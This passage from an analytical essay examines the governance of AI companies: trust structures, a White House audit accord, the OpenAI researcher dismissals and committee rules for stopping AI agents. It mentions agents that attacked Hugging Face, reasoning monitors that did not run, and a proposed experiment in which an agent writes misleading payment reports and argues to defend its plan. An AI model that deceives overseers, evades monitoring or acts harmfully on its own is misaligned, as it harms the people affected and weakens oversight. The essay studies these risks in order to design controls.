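Others may be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees do so if they act together. Before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that described a similar power for a large majority of investors. The trust agreement is not public, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how independent the trustees would be in a serious conflict.

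The founders' share has its own rule against deadlock. If most founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once. Staggered terms would also slow the removal of bad directors.

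### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

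| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a staff team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

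These commitments don't let the auditor or the internal team start or stop anything. They are valuable because they help others learn what is going on, which a board with a part-time safety committee needs. But they are voluntary and set no deadline for the audit.

The company also chooses its auditor. An auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason not to offend the company. The officials in Munich, who returned favours to keep the bribes coming, had a more serious version of this problem. An auditor on a fixed, non-renewable contract who reported to a regulator as well as to the board would have less to lose by criticising the company.

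The case for starting with something this modest is that it can be done quickly. Six rivals agreed to it within months, while a law with penalties could take years. The agreement also brings in companies that have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust.

### Could the public take a share of control?

The public already has a small share of control over OpenAI. The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general in advance about any important change to the safety committee's powers, and give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and can meet members of its board twice a year. Unlike the directors, the attorney general represents people who might be harmed and does not profit from OpenAI's success. But these powers concern the company's structure and would not help anyone stop an agent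 in an emergency.

Others want control at an international level. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. In a speech to the UN Security Council, Altman also asked for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). A demand for an agreement doesn't settle who would vote or how, and the voting rule would matter a great deal.

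Suppose six developers are each considering the same risky step, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If any of them can go ahead alone, which is roughly the position today, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If four of the six had to approve, the chance would be below 1%. Now suppose the step really is safe, and each developer has an 84% chance of recognising this. Under the same rule, they would approve it 94% of the time. If all six had to agree, they would approve it only 35% of the time. (Developers who rely on similar tests will often be wrong together, so a vote would protect them less than this.)

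An agreement could also change how much each company thinks it can achieve by holding back. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. In the Bonn experiment, where each participant could take money to have a mouse killed, people reasoned similarly when they accepted because somebody else probably would. A company may be sincere about this, and may be right that slowing down alone would achieve little, but if all six companies reason this way, none of them will slow down.

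Governments on such a committee would be rivals too. An accident anywhere could harm each government's citizens, but each also gains if its own companies win. An international body might also be slow, and a member with a veto could use it to protect a national champion.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

All these arrangements depend on employees who notice a danger and are willing to report it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

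In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the safety committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied to suspicions that they had leaked information about new model designs to the press, overstepped their jobs in dealing with outsiders, and read an executive's email. They also mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo, which they said nobody had raised with them.

They denied the leak and said they had acted within the company's working norms. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that helped examine the attack on Hugging Face, while OpenAI was still writing the relevant rules. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and reported clearing this with managers and removing sensitive details first. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive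 message and told the executive within minutes.

The letter gives only the researchers' side, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was right. A company that builds powerful AI has good reason to guard its secrets, and must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them. But even if the dismissals were fair, cautious employees who can't tell which conversations with outside evaluators are allowed will stop having them. Korbak and colleagues say this is already happening, though they were no longer at the company to see it.

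They asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Clear rules would help whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. A direct and confidential route from any employee to the safety committee would help more, because people could report a danger without first deciding whether they may tell an outsider. None of the five dated commitments under the White House accord protects an employee who does this.

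### What to expect from these arrangements

The table lists predictions and the finding behind each. "Strong" means the finding rests on simple arithmetic or many experiments, even if nobody has tested it on an AI company.

| Prediction | Finding behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| While each company can release a model alone, the most optimistic one will set the pace, even if all of them mean well | One overestimate is enough when anyone can act, as Bostrom and colleagues showed | Strong |
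| A safety committee will make fewer extreme decisions than a chief executive acting alone | Groups' choices vary less, in lotteries, gifts and bets on river ice | Strong |
| It will do better on questions that records can settle, such as whether a monitor was running, than on whether a risk is acceptable | Groups have an advantage when someone can prove an answer | Strong |
| Companies or countries will break agreements on restraint unless the others can see a breach and respond | Groups compete more than individuals, but less so when the other side reciprocates | Strong in laboratories, weak for countries |
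| A committee member who objects will often give way after discussion | Most disagreements between Schikora's officials ended in a corrupt deal | Weak, from 28 pairs |
| Trustees without shares will approve fewer profitable risks than founders with shares | Fixed pay reduced lying in Weisel and Shalvi's pairs | Weak, from small sums and one team |
| Auditors who report to outsiders will restrain managers more than auditors who report only to the managers | German groups gained little from lying when a charity received their records | Weak for groups |
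| Committees will guard more carefully against harm to people they can picture than against a small risk to everyone | German groups lied less when a hospital charity paid | Weak |
| Members will accept a risk more easily if the profits go to a good cause | Pairs cheated more when a free charitable gift came with it | Weak, from one experiment |

The last of these could affect both companies. OpenAI's foundation pays for its charitable work from a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. A director who wants to approve a risky but profitable release can think of the diseases the money might cure. That may be a good reason, and an honest director could find it persuasive. But directors of an ordinary company face less of this pressure to approve, and it remains even when trustees own no shares.

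OpenAI's record bears on two of the predictions. The safety committee's two formal delays are evidence against the prediction that objectors always give way, although the discussions in which members may have let other models through are not public. The board's overnight dismissal of the chief executive in 2023 runs against the prediction that groups avoid extremes. One case does not overturn a tendency, but the directors had to agree only among themselves, while the decision's success also depended on employees and investors.

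### One person in charge, or a slow committee?

The obvious alternative to a committee is one accountable person. A chief executive can decide within minutes and can't shift responsibility onto colleagues. In the Munich experiment, people deciding alone also lied less than groups did. But nobody else checks that person's decisions. If they are unusually reckless, or just exhausted, an obedient agent will carry out a bad decision at once.

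A committee reduces this danger, but it has to meet and may fail to agree, and each member may assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. Groups did better than individuals in the guessing game only after practice, so a committee may handle its first emergency no better than one person would.

Much of the harm from delay comes from using the same rule to start an action and to stop it. Suppose each of five committee members would independently recognise a dangerous agent 60% of the time. The committee would stop the agent 68% of the time if stopping it required a majority, and 99% of the time if any one member could stop it. Letting any one member stop an agent also causes more false alarms. If each member would wrongly stop a harmless agent 5% of the time, the committee would do so 23% of the time under this rule and almost never under majority rule.

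A false alarm usually does little damage if it pauses an agent for two hours, but a lot if it cancels a useful project. A committee could therefore let any member order a short pause but require a majority to restart the agent or shut it down for good. The 99% is probably too optimistic, because members who know that anyone can press the button may wait for someone else to do it, as some willing payers did in Hamburg. Making one named member responsible for watching at any given time would help. Agents that can't safely be paused, such as one running a hospital's power supply, would need a tested fallback instead.

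### What committee experiments leave out

In nearly every experiment on group decisions, the problem stays the same while people talk, but an AI agent may keep acting while a committee deliberates. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 actions in a weekend, or about one every ten seconds if they worked for 48 hours. At that rate, a committee that needed six hours to assemble would have met after some 2,100 actions. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Groups' faster learning is of little use if the agent finishes acting before the committee first meets.

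An agent may also know far more than the committee. When only the agent understands a piece of code or a contract, no member can prove the right answer to the others, so they have to settle a factual question by deciding whether to trust the agent. Members who can't check a claim may accept whichever explanation is easiest to repeat, much as investment clubs bought shares in admired companies.

The agent may even write the reports, whereas participants in the experiments could rely on the facts the researchers gave them. Suppose each of three managers would judge a payment correctly 80% of the time from separate evidence. Their majority vote would be right 90% of the time. If all three instead rely on one report by the agent, and the report is misleading 20% of the time, their vote will be right 80% of the time, the same as one manager alone. Even the outside researchers who investigated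 the attack used one of the models involved to analyse most of the evidence.

People can partly check an agent by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of this reasoning did not run during the tests that led to the attack. Korbak and colleagues warn that the reasoning of the most advanced models is becoming less useful for monitoring. If they are right, committees will depend more on what agents choose to report.

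### An experiment that could fill the gap

Researchers could test these features with a simulated payment agent. Each steward would be either one person or a committee of three who talk by video. The agent plans 40 payments and writes a report on them. Thirty are ordinary. In the other ten, the agent withholds money owed to a real charity and labels the payments "disputed invoices" in its report. The charity loses whatever the agent saves, and the stewards earn a share of it. The agent follows a script so that every steward faces the same payments and misleading report.

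The researchers would vary two things at random. For half of the stewards, the agent waits for permission to begin. For the rest, it processes one payment every ten seconds until they stop it, so a committee that talks for three minutes lets 18 payments through. Half of the stewards in each condition see only the agent's report. The others also receive five original records, which an outside checker draws at random. At least one of these records has a 78% chance of revealing the money owed to the charity.

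Everyone would record a private choice before any discussion, so the researchers could compare each committee with the aggregation benchmark. People deciding alone would write down their reasons, as in several earlier experiments. The main measures would be how much the charity lost and how many ordinary payments the stewards blocked. The second measure is needed because a steward who blocks every payment prevents losses but is of no use to the charity.

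Varying speed, source of information and type of steward gives eight conditions. If 40% of lone stewards and 25% of committees let the agent keep the charity's money, the researchers would need about 150 stewards in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 2,400 people, because each committee has three members. The video experiment on lying had 1,677 participants, so a study of this size is feasible.

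If committees did better than individuals only when they saw original records, a company should pay for an independent checker before it adds another committee member. If they did better only when the agent waited, the company should build the agent to pause. A scripted agent can't argue, so in a second stage the researchers could replace it with a language model that is told which invoices are really in dispute. The model would answer the committee's questions, with instructions to defend its plan. The researchers could then measure how often one sceptical member persuades the other two, and how often the agent persuades the sceptic.
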